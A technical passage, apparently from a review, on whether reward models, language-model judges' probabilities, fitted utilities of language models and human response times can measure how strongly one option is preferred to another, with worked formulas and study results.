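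In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined whether the gaps between a reward model's scores give correct probabilities. They took reward models from RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four candidate answers, and used Luce's rule to turn the four scores into probabilities of being the best. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70 per cent chance of being best are the best about 70 per cent of the time. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because one small slip can make a mathematical answer wrong.

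The study used the benchmark's correct answers as its standard, so it doesn't test how strongly people prefer the best answer. Even perfect calibration wouldn't show this, because a model that correctly gave the better answer a 99 per cent chance in both the typo and the medical error cases would assign the same gap to each.

*TrustRoboReward* (2026) does compare reward models with fine-grained human ratings, but for robot tasks, not written answers. On 1,000 test cases, its best model's judgments had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the human ratings when the model scored one attempt at a time and 0.55 when it compared two. The other models' judgments also agreed more closely with the human ratings when the models compared attempts. These correlations are moderate, and a rank correlation measures only order, so it could reach 1 even if the sizes of the gaps were badly wrong.

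## Do a language-model judge's probabilities say how much better an answer is?

A language model that compares the two answers in place of a human annotator is called a language-model judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labels from a judge cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people. A judge can also attach a probability to each verdict, such as 90 per cent for answer A, whereas an annotator usually gives only the verdict. If that probability measured how much better A is, it would supply the information about strength of preference that single labels lack.

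### Three kinds of graded label

Researchers can get a graded label from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, or pieces of text. Lee and colleagues showed the judge two answers, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was better. Suppose the judge gives the token "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" a probability of 0.06, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaling these two probabilities to add up to 1 gives 0.90 for the first answer.

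Another way is to ask the same question many times and count the verdicts. If the model answers without reasoning first, the share of verdicts for A approaches the token probability as the number of samples grows. With ten samples and a true probability of 0.90, that share has a standard error of 0.09.

This share depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so a judge that picked A 73 per cent of the time would pick it 88 per cent of the time. At a temperature of zero it would pick A every time. A developer can therefore set part of the noise in a judge's choices, whereas an observer has to estimate the noise in a person's choices.

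The judge can also rate each answer separately. In one of Lee and colleagues' methods, it rates an answer from 1 to 10, and the label is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. Suppose the probabilities for two answers are as follows.

| Rating | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mean | 7.6 | 6.6 |

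The most likely rating is 7 for both, so a developer who kept only that rating would record a tie. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the mean with the most likely judgment for four judges released in 2024. The mean picked the better answer more accurately in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o rated answers separately, its most likely ratings tied on 17 per cent of pairs, and the mean was 72 per cent accurate on those pairs. The probabilities therefore contain information about which answer is better that the most likely judgment leaves out.

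### Averaging over both orders

Judges often favour the answer in one position, first or second. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and average the results. If the judge gives A a probability of 90 per cent when A comes first and 40 per cent when A comes second, the label for A is 65 per cent.

Averaging the probabilities is better than averaging the verdicts. In this example the judge picks A in one order and B in the other, so the verdicts cancel out, but the average probability is still higher for A. When Wang and colleagues switched from combining verdicts to combining probabilities, the accuracy of one small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 57 to 73 per cent.

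But averaging also changes the size of the label. Suppose the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the answer in first place. The log-odds for A are 2.20 in one order and −0.41 in the other, so without the bias they would be 0.90, or 71 per cent. The averaged label of 65 per cent has log-odds of only 0.62. If the bias were 4 and the underlying log-odds were still 0.90, the judge would give A 99 per cent in one order and 4 per cent in the other. These average to 52 per cent, which has log-odds of 0.07. A pair can therefore get a weak label because the judge is sensitive to position, even if one answer is clearly better.

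Some uses of a judge's probabilities require them only to show how reliable a verdict is, which is a weaker requirement than showing how much better an answer is. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), for example, uses the averaged probability only to decide which verdicts to trust. It converts the probability into an uncertainty score that is highest at an even split, and discards verdicts whose score is above a threshold. With a target error rate of 10 per cent, the error rate among the remaining verdicts was 9.7 to 9.9 per cent.

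### How confidence becomes reward

Training a reward model on these labels makes the stronger demand. Let q be the judge's probability for A, g the reward gap between A and B, and p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)) the probability that the reward model predicts. Lee and colleagues train with the loss

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Since p changes with g at the rate p(1 − p), the slope of the loss is

−q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = p − q.

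The loss falls while p is below q and rises once p is above it, so it is smallest when p = q. Solving for the gap gives

g = ln(q/(1 − q)).

The best-fitting reward gap is the log-odds of the judge's probability.

| Judge's probability for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 |

A label below 1 keeps the reward gap finite, which a single human label does not, but the judge's confidence then determines the size of that gap. Moving from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds as much to the gap as moving from 50 to 91 per cent, although it hardly changes the judge's expected accuracy. Training pulls a reward model towards these gaps, though the model has to compromise between pairs because they share its parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the method as replacing the human choice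 probability with the judge's, and warns that an overconfident judge can distort what the language model learns.

The method can still work well. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, people preferred summaries from a model trained on a judge's labels to those from a baseline without that training 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a model trained on human labels. People had no preference between the two trained models. These results don't show that the reward gaps were the right size. To compare the judge with human annotators, Lee and colleagues rounded its probabilities, so that a label of 60 per cent counted the same as one of 99 per cent.

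### Equally sure about a typo and a danger

A language-model judge has the same problem with the spelling mistake and the dangerous health advice from the previous section. If it is 99 per cent sure which answer is better in both cases, both reward gaps are 4.6, even if the judge is perfectly calibrated. If the danger is subtle and the judge is only 70 per cent sure, the gap for the health advice is 0.85, so avoiding the typo adds more than five times as much reward as avoiding the danger.

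Some researchers train judges to predict how people's opinions divide. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains a judge to state the share of annotators who would prefer an answer. When several people have labelled a pair, the judge learns from their average. When there is only one label, it can learn from a reward based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the label. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer A, stating p costs on average

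0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²,

which is smallest at p = 0.7. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) applies a similar idea to ratings, training the judge's distribution of ratings to match that of human annotators. Success at either task would make the labels better estimates of agreement between people, who might agree just as completely about the typo as about the danger.

Ratings are a more promising measure of how much better an answer is, because the judge can give the correct answers 9, the answer with the typo 8 and the dangerous answer 1. Lee and colleagues used the mean rating directly as the reward, without taking log-odds. But the step from 8 to 9 may not represent the same difference in quality as the step from 1 to 2, and an answer far worse than the dangerous one cannot be rated below 1.

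A judge could also state the strength of a preference in dollars. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such answers agree with one another. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One type of question asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and another asked what price change would make the person indifferent between two offers. If a model's answers to the first type are $200 for one room and $260 for another, its answer to the second type should imply that the person would pay $60 more for the $260 room.

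The researchers asked each model each question 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. No single set of dollar values fitted any model's answers to all the questions. Depending on the model, the answers to the two types of question differed by more than sampling error in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 13 per cent. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Asking for sizes directly may therefore be good enough for some purposes, but a developer would have to check this for each kind of item.

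### Reasoning, overconfidence and further training

Judges often reason in writing before they give a verdict. This makes the token probability much less informative, because the judge has usually named the winner in its reasoning and the final token repeats it. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a language model to label which of two answers was less harmful. When the model answered without reasoning, its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and training on them worked much better than training on probabilities rounded to 0 or 1. When it reasoned first, nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

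The researchers responded by clamping the probabilities. Limiting them to between 20 and 80 per cent helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40 and 60 per cent helped more. The narrower limits cap the reward gap at ln(60/40), or 0.41. Since almost every label was near 0 or 100 per cent before clamping, almost every pair ended up with the same target of 0.41. The labels kept the direction of each preference but almost no information about its strength, yet the trained model's answers became less extreme and, in the researchers' judgment, better.

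Sampling the reasoning several times and averaging the probabilities can recover some of the lost gradation. If the reasoning favours A in seven samples out of ten, and the judge always gives 99 per cent to the answer its reasoning favours, the average for A is about 70 per cent. *Constitutional AI* reports a small gain in accuracy from averaging over five samples. Five is too few to estimate the share well, because if the reasoning favours A 70 per cent of the time, there is about a 17 per cent chance that all five samples will favour A.

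Wang and colleagues measured how much reasoning narrows the distribution of a judge's judgments. When GPT-4o chose between two answers on RewardBench, the distribution's average standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy was slightly higher without reasoning, at 90.5 per cent against 88.6. But some smaller judges needed reasoning, and Lee and colleagues found that it consistently brought their judge closer to human preferences. Reasoning can therefore improve a judge's verdict while making its probability less useful for measuring how much better an answer is.

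Recent studies find that token probabilities are often badly overconfident. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared token probabilities with probabilities that the judge stated in words on 490 pairs of answers. The average calibration error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. When the token probability for answer A was below 20 per cent, it averaged 3 per cent, but A won 31 per cent of the time. In log-odds, these figures are −3.5 and −0.8, so a reward model trained on these token probabilities would learn a gap more than four times too large.

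A higher stated probability also did not always mean a higher win rate for A. A won 53 per cent of the time when the judge gave it a probability between 40 and 60 per cent, but only 46 per cent of the time when the probability was between 60 and 80 per cent. Some of this may be chance, but even the weaker claim, that a more confident verdict reflects a larger difference, needs testing for each judge.

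*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges on which of two texts was more relevant to a search query. On one dataset, a Gemma model's average confidence was 97.9 per cent when it was right and 96.4 per cent when it was wrong. In about three quarters of the pairs where swapping the texts reversed the verdict, the judge was more than 95 per cent confident both times. Averaging over the two orders gives roughly even splits for these pairs, which removes some of the worst overconfidence, but it can't correct a judge that is confidently wrong in both orders. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also finds that confidence is considerably higher than accuracy, and reports that combining several judges improves calibration.

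Further training can change a judge's confidence without changing which answers it prefers. If training doubles the judge's log-odds on every pair, the judge picks the same answers and ranks the pairs in the same order of confidence, but every reward gap doubles. Adjusting the penalty β can undo a uniform change, but not one confined to questions about code. Those questions would then carry more weight, even though the judge still preferred the same answers to them.

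### Utilities fitted to a model's own choices

Researchers have also used choice frequencies to estimate what language models themselves value. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and they also swapped the order of the two outcomes.

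They then fitted a version of Thurstone's law of comparative judgment that gives each outcome its own average utility and variance and sets every correlation to zero.

The fitted utilities predicted choices on new pairs more accurately for larger models. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have coherent value systems.

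Their most striking results are exchange rates. For outcomes such as saving N people from a given country, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utilities, with a separate a and b for each country, and calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as one life from another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan.

This figure depends on the size of the fitted gaps. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp((b₂ − b₁)/a), so a rate of 10 means the difference in b is 2.3 times the slope. Noise that is the same in every comparison cancels out of this ratio. But saving 20 people from a country is better in every respect than saving 10 from the same country, so the language model may choose between those outcomes more consistently than between countries. The fitted model treats the utilities as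 independent draws, so it cannot account for the similarity between outcomes in the same country. If this made the fitted slope twice as steep as it should be, a true rate of 10 would appear as 3.2, which would understate how unequally the language model values lives. If comparisons of quantity were instead noisier than comparisons between countries, the fitted rate would overstate the inequality.

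### Wording and order

The prompt presents two "observations about the state of the world" without specifying that choosing one rules out the other. A model might therefore answer as if it were comparing two pieces of news. A critic reran part of the experiment with explicit wording, in which one group lives and the other dies, and found much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers replied that they had meant to compare the states of the world that each piece of news implies, and that adding "who would otherwise die" had barely affected the sizes of the preferences. They agreed that the models do not have a single utility function, and reported that letting a model reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one.

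Mazeika and colleagues checked whether utilities stayed similar when they changed the language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels, or added long passages of unrelated software text. The utilities from these different versions were highly correlated for the two models they tested. This is good evidence that the general ranking is stable, but weaker evidence that the sizes of the gaps between utilities are stable. A correlation stays at 1 if every gap doubles, and a high correlation across hundreds of outcomes still allows large changes in particular gaps.

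The order of the options sometimes determines the answer. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option had that letter. It reliably chose the money when the amount was raised to $10,000, and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret a constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and averaging over the two orders turns it into an even split. They support this interpretation by showing that utilities fitted to averaged choices predict new choices better.

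The even split supports placing the two options close together on the scale, but it may reflect doubt rather than equal value, as it can in people. It would also be a coincidence if the car were worth exactly $3,000. More likely, the model answers "A" over a range of sums, which makes the even split resemble a difference too small to notice.

### Is there a single utility scale?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether one ranking plus noise can explain a model's choices. Seven open-weight models compared every pair among 50 jokes, 50 cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 people, one of whom a runaway car must kill. On nearly every task, nearly every model violated strong stochastic transitivity more than sampling error would explain. The violations remained when the researchers held the wording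 and the order of the options fixed.

The paper states that every random utility model implies strong stochastic transitivity, but this is true only if the noise has the same distribution for every option. Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance, so their model can accommodate many violations of it. Their model can't accommodate a cycle of majority choices, because the outcome with the higher average utility must win more than half the time whatever the variances. Chawla and colleagues describe such a cycle in gpt-oss-20b, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

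The researchers propose that a model contains several rankings and draws one of them at random for each answer. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted choices on new pairs better than a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the half-lives and runaway car tasks. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. If this account is right, a 70 per cent probability of choosing A may mean that rankings favouring A make up 70 per cent of the mixture, and it wouldn't measure how much better A is in any of them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a mixture from noise that is correlated across options. The result also varies between models. A single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on every task except the jokes.

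Even where one utility scale predicts choices well, it may not predict anything else. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of new choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low on that model's own scale. Other models judged the work without seeing this promise.

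Entries written for a high-utility outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. The models had room to improve, because entries written after a direct appeal for effort beat those written without one 77 per cent of the time. They also responded to some consequences, since entries that would fund a harmful cause won 40 per cent of the time against entries with no cause attached. If strength of preference means what a chooser would do to get the better option, a large fitted gap between two outcomes did not indicate a strong preference in these tasks.

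## What other evidence can separate strength of preference from noise?

Choice frequencies give a utility gap only as a multiple of the noise, so separating the two requires other evidence. The easiest to collect is how long each choice takes. People are slower to say which of two lines is longer when the lengths are close, and they also tend to be slower to choose between options they value about equally.

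Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, timed 712 people as they answered 27 questions, such as whether they preferred $54 today or $55 in 117 days. The researchers used the choices to estimate how steeply people discounted delayed money, and therefore how close in value the two payments in each question were. People took longest when the values were closest. After adjusting for practice, this closeness accounted for 50 to 61 per cent of the variation in questions' average response times.

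The researchers then estimated discount rates from response times alone. These estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with those from choices, but each set contained only three numbers, one for each group of participants. Splitting the questions by size of reward as well gave nine numbers in each set and a correlation of 0.82. The estimates of noise did not agree, with a correlation of −0.66 across the three groups. The response times therefore contained information about value, but they did not confirm how noisy the choices were. They were also too erratic to estimate individual people's discount rates, with one answer taking 59 seconds when the study's average was 3.4 seconds.

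### When noise is lopsided

Even the direction of a preference can be hard to infer if the noise favours one option. In an earlier example, coffee seemed slightly better on six mornings in ten and tea seemed much better on the other four, so the drinker usually chose coffee even though tea's average value was higher.

In *Time will tell* (2021), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer show how such noise can arise naturally. In their example, a woman whose attitude to risk varies from day to day chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of 20. She takes the sure payment 60 per cent of the time. But on average the gamble seems slightly better to her, because the sure payment seems better by at most 0.83 units on her cautious days, while the gamble can seem better by as much as 2.31 on her bold days.

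They assume that a choice is faster when the gap seems larger on that occasion, whichever option it favours. Response times then reveal the lopsidedness, because the drinker takes tea quickly and coffee slowly. They prove that A is worth at least as much as B if, for every time t,

p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t).

Here p is the probability that she chooses A, F_A(t) is the share of her A choices that she makes within time t, and F_B(t) is the same share for B. The condition requires that, by any time t, she is at least as likely to have chosen A as B.

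Choices made within time t are the ones where the apparent gap between A and B was larger than some size that depends on t, and each choice goes to the option the gap favoured. The condition therefore means that apparent gaps above any given size favour A at least as often as they favour B, so the average gap cannot favour B.

In the tea and coffee example, neither drink meets the condition, because tea is ahead at early deadlines and coffee at late ones. The observer cannot infer that tea is better, but avoids wrongly inferring that coffee is.

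The condition allows the option chosen more often to be chosen somewhat more slowly. If the drinker takes tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time and makes half of her coffee choices within a second, she needs to make only about 18.5 per cent of her tea choices within a second to meet the condition. If she chooses each equally often, the share of tea choices made within any given time must be at least as large as the share of coffee choices. If her tea choices are faster, the observer can infer that tea is worth more to her, whereas in a Fechnerian model an even split always means equal value.

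Applying this test has no disadvantage if the probit or logit model is correct, because any model with symmetric noise produces choices and times that meet the condition. For a single pair of options, however, every combination of frequencies and times fits some model of this kind, so an observer who has seen only one pair cannot check whether larger gaps make choices faster.

### Ordering gaps when noise differs

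If the noise is symmetric, choice frequencies are enough to show which option is better, and response times can also show which of two gaps is larger. Suppose A is better than B by v, and a person chooses A with probability p. By symmetry, the gap seems larger than 2v as often as it seems to favour B, which is 1 − p of the time. The occasions when it seems larger than 2v produce her fastest choices of A, and they make up a fraction (1 − p)/p of all her choices of A. The time by which she has made that fraction therefore depends on v but not on the amount of noise, so a shorter time means a larger gap.

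Response times can reveal the error in Thurstone's handwriting example, where the better specimen always won 71 per cent of the time even though the gaps between neighbouring specimens were 1, 1.5 and 2.25. Suppose a single judge takes 1/g seconds when two specimens seem g units apart. When she chooses the better specimen, the fastest 41 per cent of her choices would take at most 0.50 seconds for the smallest gap, 0.33 for the middle one and 0.22 for the largest. Shorter times therefore correspond to larger gaps, provided that time depends on the apparent gap in the same way for every pair. If fine handwriting takes longer to study, ranking the gaps by time may give the wrong order.

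Adding the Fechnerian assumption lets an observer predict exact frequencies for new pairs without knowing the link function. Suppose the drinker takes tea over milk 88 per cent of the time and coffee over milk 73 per cent, and nobody has offered her tea and coffee together. The gap between coffee and milk seems larger than it really is on half of all occasions, which produces the fastest 68 per cent of her coffee choices. Let θ be the time by which she has made them. The probability that she would choose tea over coffee is then

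0.88 × the share of her tea choices over milk that she makes within θ.

If that share is 83 per cent, she should take tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, as the logit model predicts. If it is 74 per cent, she should take tea 65 per cent of the time, as a straight-line link function predicts. The prediction comes from the times rather than from an assumption about the curve.

### The drift-diffusion model

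Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model to explain choices and response times jointly. In this model, evidence X starts at zero and moves with a steady drift of v per second, plus a random disturbance whose standard deviation over one second is s. The person chooses A when X reaches a and B when it reaches −a. The drift v represents the utility gap, and the threshold a represents caution, meaning how much evidence she requires before deciding.

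To find the choice probability, we can use the fact that the average of exp(−2vX/s²) stays at 1 as evidence accumulates, because the effects of the drift and the disturbance cancel. At the moment of choice, X is a with probability p and −a with probability 1 − p, so

p × exp(−2av/s²) + (1 − p) × exp(2av/s²) = 1.

Solving for p gives the logistic curve, with log-odds of

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2av/s².

This is the logit model with σ = s²/(2a), so choice frequencies that suggest low noise may instead result from a high level of caution.

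The average time follows from the average position of X. Only the drift moves the evidence on average, so its average position at the moment of choice is v × mean time. That position is also pa − (1 − p)a, which equals (2p − 1)a. Therefore

(2p − 1) / mean time = v/a.

These formulas can help explain why the tea drinker took tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time after a bad night's sleep and 88 per cent after a good one. If she took two seconds on average after the bad night, the possible explanations predict different times after the good one:

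| What changed after the good night | Chooses tea | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Drift doubled | 88% | 1.7 seconds |
| Variance of the noise (s²) halved | 88% | 3.3 seconds |
| Caution doubled | 88% | 6.6 seconds |

Choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but response times can if only one of drift, caution and noise changed. If more than one changed, the explanation is still ambiguous. An average response time of 3.3 seconds would also fit a rise of 41 per cent in both drift and caution, with no change in noise. Multiplying caution (a), drift (v) and noise (s) by the same number changes neither choices nor response times.

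An observer therefore has to hold something constant. If caution is the same in two comparisons, (2p − 1)/mean time gives the ratio of their drifts, however much the noise differs. If the noise is the same, the observer can allow caution to differ, because

v/s = √(log-odds × (2p − 1) / (2 × mean time)).

An observer who has response times can assume equal caution instead of equal noise. That assumption may be easier to defend when the same person makes similar choices in one sitting.

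Response times can also help when one option always wins. The log-odds are then infinite, but (2p − 1)/mean time equals 1/mean time, which is finite. Easy comparisons are still a problem, though. If the drinker takes the $10.10 voucher over the $10.00 one in half a second every time, the ratio is 2, compared with 0.23 for tea over coffee after the bad night. The drift would appear almost nine times as large for the vouchers, although she would pay 30 cents to have tea instead of coffee and the larger voucher is worth only 10 cents more.

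Recorded times include reading and pressing a button as well as deciding. Suppose an annotator takes 30 seconds to read two answers from a language model and two seconds to decide between them. With a shorter pair, she takes 10 seconds to read and the same two seconds to decide. If she chooses her preferred answer equally often in both pairs, an observer who used the total times would estimate a drift 2.7 times as large for the shorter pair.

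### Estimating preferences from times

The ratio v/a is also useful when each pair appears only once, as Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) show in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. They code each choice as z = 1 or z = −1, record its time t, and look for a function g of the options' attributes that minimises the average of

t × g²/2 − z × g.

For each pair, this average is smallest when g is the average z divided by the average t, or (2p − 1)/mean time. Because g depends on attributes such as the size and delay of a payment, choices from different pairs all help estimate it. The ratio is also correct if the evidence sometimes starts nearer to one boundary, as long as the starting points average to zero.

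The researchers tested the method on 100 people who each made about 140 choices between money now and $10 later. They fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and used it to predict the rest. The drift-diffusion model mispredicted 6.3 per cent of these choices when fitted with response times and 7.5 per cent when fitted without them, a difference of about one choice in 80. Including response times had a clearer effect on the estimated preferences, making almost 90 per cent of people appear more patient. The method assumes that each person's caution is constant, so an observer could mistake extra care over long delays for a weaker preference.

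Researchers have begun to adapt this approach to training language models. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) allow annotators' tastes to differ but assume that all annotators are equally cautious, and they estimate that shared level of caution from how rare very fast answers are. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead fixes the boundaries at ±½ for everyone. If an annotator's boundaries were actually at ±1, the drift calculated from her ratio would be half its true size. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times.

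### Using only the order of the times

Kaufmann and colleagues make a weaker assumption in their method, ResponseRank. They compare response times only within a group of similar judgments, such as those by one annotator, and treat a faster choice as a sign of a stronger preference, regardless of how much faster it is.

Training then applies Luce's rule to whole comparisons. Suppose an annotator makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. The target ranking puts the fast comparison first, the slow one second and an artificial comparison with a gap of zero last. If the reward model gives gaps of 1.7 and 0.5 to the fast and slow comparisons, this ranking has a probability of

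exp(1.7)/(exp(1.7) + exp(0.5) + 1) × exp(0.5)/(exp(0.5) + 1) = 0.42.

If the gaps are reversed, the probability is only 0.17, so training favours a larger gap for the faster choice. The comparison with a gap of zero also makes the model favour the answer that the annotator chose. When a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data as the standard method to match its accuracy and its measurement of utility gaps. The simulated annotators worked at different speeds, and a rival method that interpreted response times the same way for everyone did worse than using no times. Shuffling the times also made ResponseRank perform worse, so its improvement came from the information in them. But the researchers had generated the times so that larger utility gaps led to faster choices. The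 simulations therefore show that ResponseRank can use this information, but they don't show whether human annotators' response times contain it.

Real annotation times were much less useful. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on MultiPref, a dataset of 227 people's judgments of language model answers. Ranking comparisons by response time worked poorly, even when they grouped the comparisons by annotator and length. They suggest this is because the recorded time also included stating how strong each preference was, judging several qualities separately and justifying the answers.

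The successful version of the method used agreement among four annotators instead. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points and matched the standard method's result there with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. This supports ranking comparisons by some signal of strength, but it is not evidence that response times provide such a signal.

### Ratings, exchanges, gambles and prices

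An observer can also ask about strength of preference more directly. Each way of asking measures a particular kind of strength, and interpreting the sizes of the answers requires an assumption specific to that method.

| Method | What it measures | Assumption needed to compare sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Choice frequency | Consistency | The noise is the same for every pair |
| Response time | How quickly evidence favours an option | Caution and reading time are the same, or the observer can correct for them |
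| Rating | Felt intensity | Each step on the scale means the same amount |
| Choice between two improvements | Which improvement she would give up for the other | One improvement does not change the value of the other |
| Gamble | What she would risk | Attitudes to risk reflect only differences in value |
| Price | What she would pay | Every dollar matters equally to her |

Without using a rating scale, the observer could ask the drinker which of two improvements is larger, such as whether she would rather exchange milk for coffee or coffee for tea. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, a full ranking of such differences determines utility except for the choice of zero and unit. Such a ranking gives the same kind of scale as Debreu's theorem, but from judgments about improvements instead of choice frequencies. But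 the questions are harder to answer because the person has to consider up to four options at once.

With improvements, gambles and prices, the observer can adjust the offer until the person's choices split evenly, as with the 30-cent surcharge on tea. Symmetric noise does not change which offer produces an even split. But when her choices are very noisy, they stay close to an even split over a wide range of offers, so the observer needs more observations to find the right one.

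### Valuations have noise too

Asking someone to state a price is faster than searching for an even split, but the answer has noise of its own. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, study how this affects comparisons between choices and valuations. In their model, a person values a gamble at y*. When she chooses between the gamble and a sure sum y, she takes the sum if

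y > y* + choice noise.

When she states the gamble's value, she gives

y* + valuation noise.

The noise in choices and the noise in valuations both average zero, but one may be larger than the other. Suppose a person values a gamble at $12 and the noise is normal, with a standard deviation of $4 for choices and $2 for valuations. She chooses $14 over the gamble 69 per cent of the time, but when asked what the gamble is worth, she states less than $14 84 per cent of the time. An observer might conclude that she likes the gamble more when choosing than when pricing it, although she values it at $12 in both cases.

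Noise distorts the valuations less than the choice frequencies here. If she states the value many times, the average approaches $12 however noisy her answers are. Her choice frequencies at $14 approach 69 per cent, which shows only that the $2 difference is half a noise unit, not how large it is in dollars. This advantage of valuations depends on the noise averaging zero. Enke and Graeber found that people who are unsure of their answers value long shots more and good bets less, which suggests that the noise doesn't always average zero.

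Psychologists have often treated disagreement between choices and valuations as evidence that people have no stable preferences. In a typical experiment, people choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 323 older experiments of this kind and 424 newer ones. People favoured the safer option more in choices than in valuations in 72 per cent of the older experiments and 80 per cent of the newer ones.

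Much of this disagreement could be noise. If both kinds of noise are symmetric, a person with one stable preference should favour the same option more than half the time under both methods, though the two frequencies can differ. The researchers extended this prediction to groups by assuming that people's preferences are also symmetric and unrelated to their noise. They could then reject the hypothesis of stable preferences in only 20 per cent of the older experiments and 12 per cent of the newer ones.

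A more demanding test gave a different answer. The newer experiments recorded choices and valuations by the same people, so the researchers could estimate the average preference under each method. Assuming normal distributions, they found that the averages differed in 77 or 82 per cent of 84 sets of experiments, depending on how they estimated them. Some of these apparent differences may come from the assumption of normality, because the stated valuations were not symmetric around their average.

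Choices implied more risk aversion than valuations in about half of the sets and less in the other half. Choices tended to look more cautious than valuations when people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome gamble, but less cautious when the gamble had three outcomes. Adjusting every valuation in the same direction therefore cannot correct for the difference.
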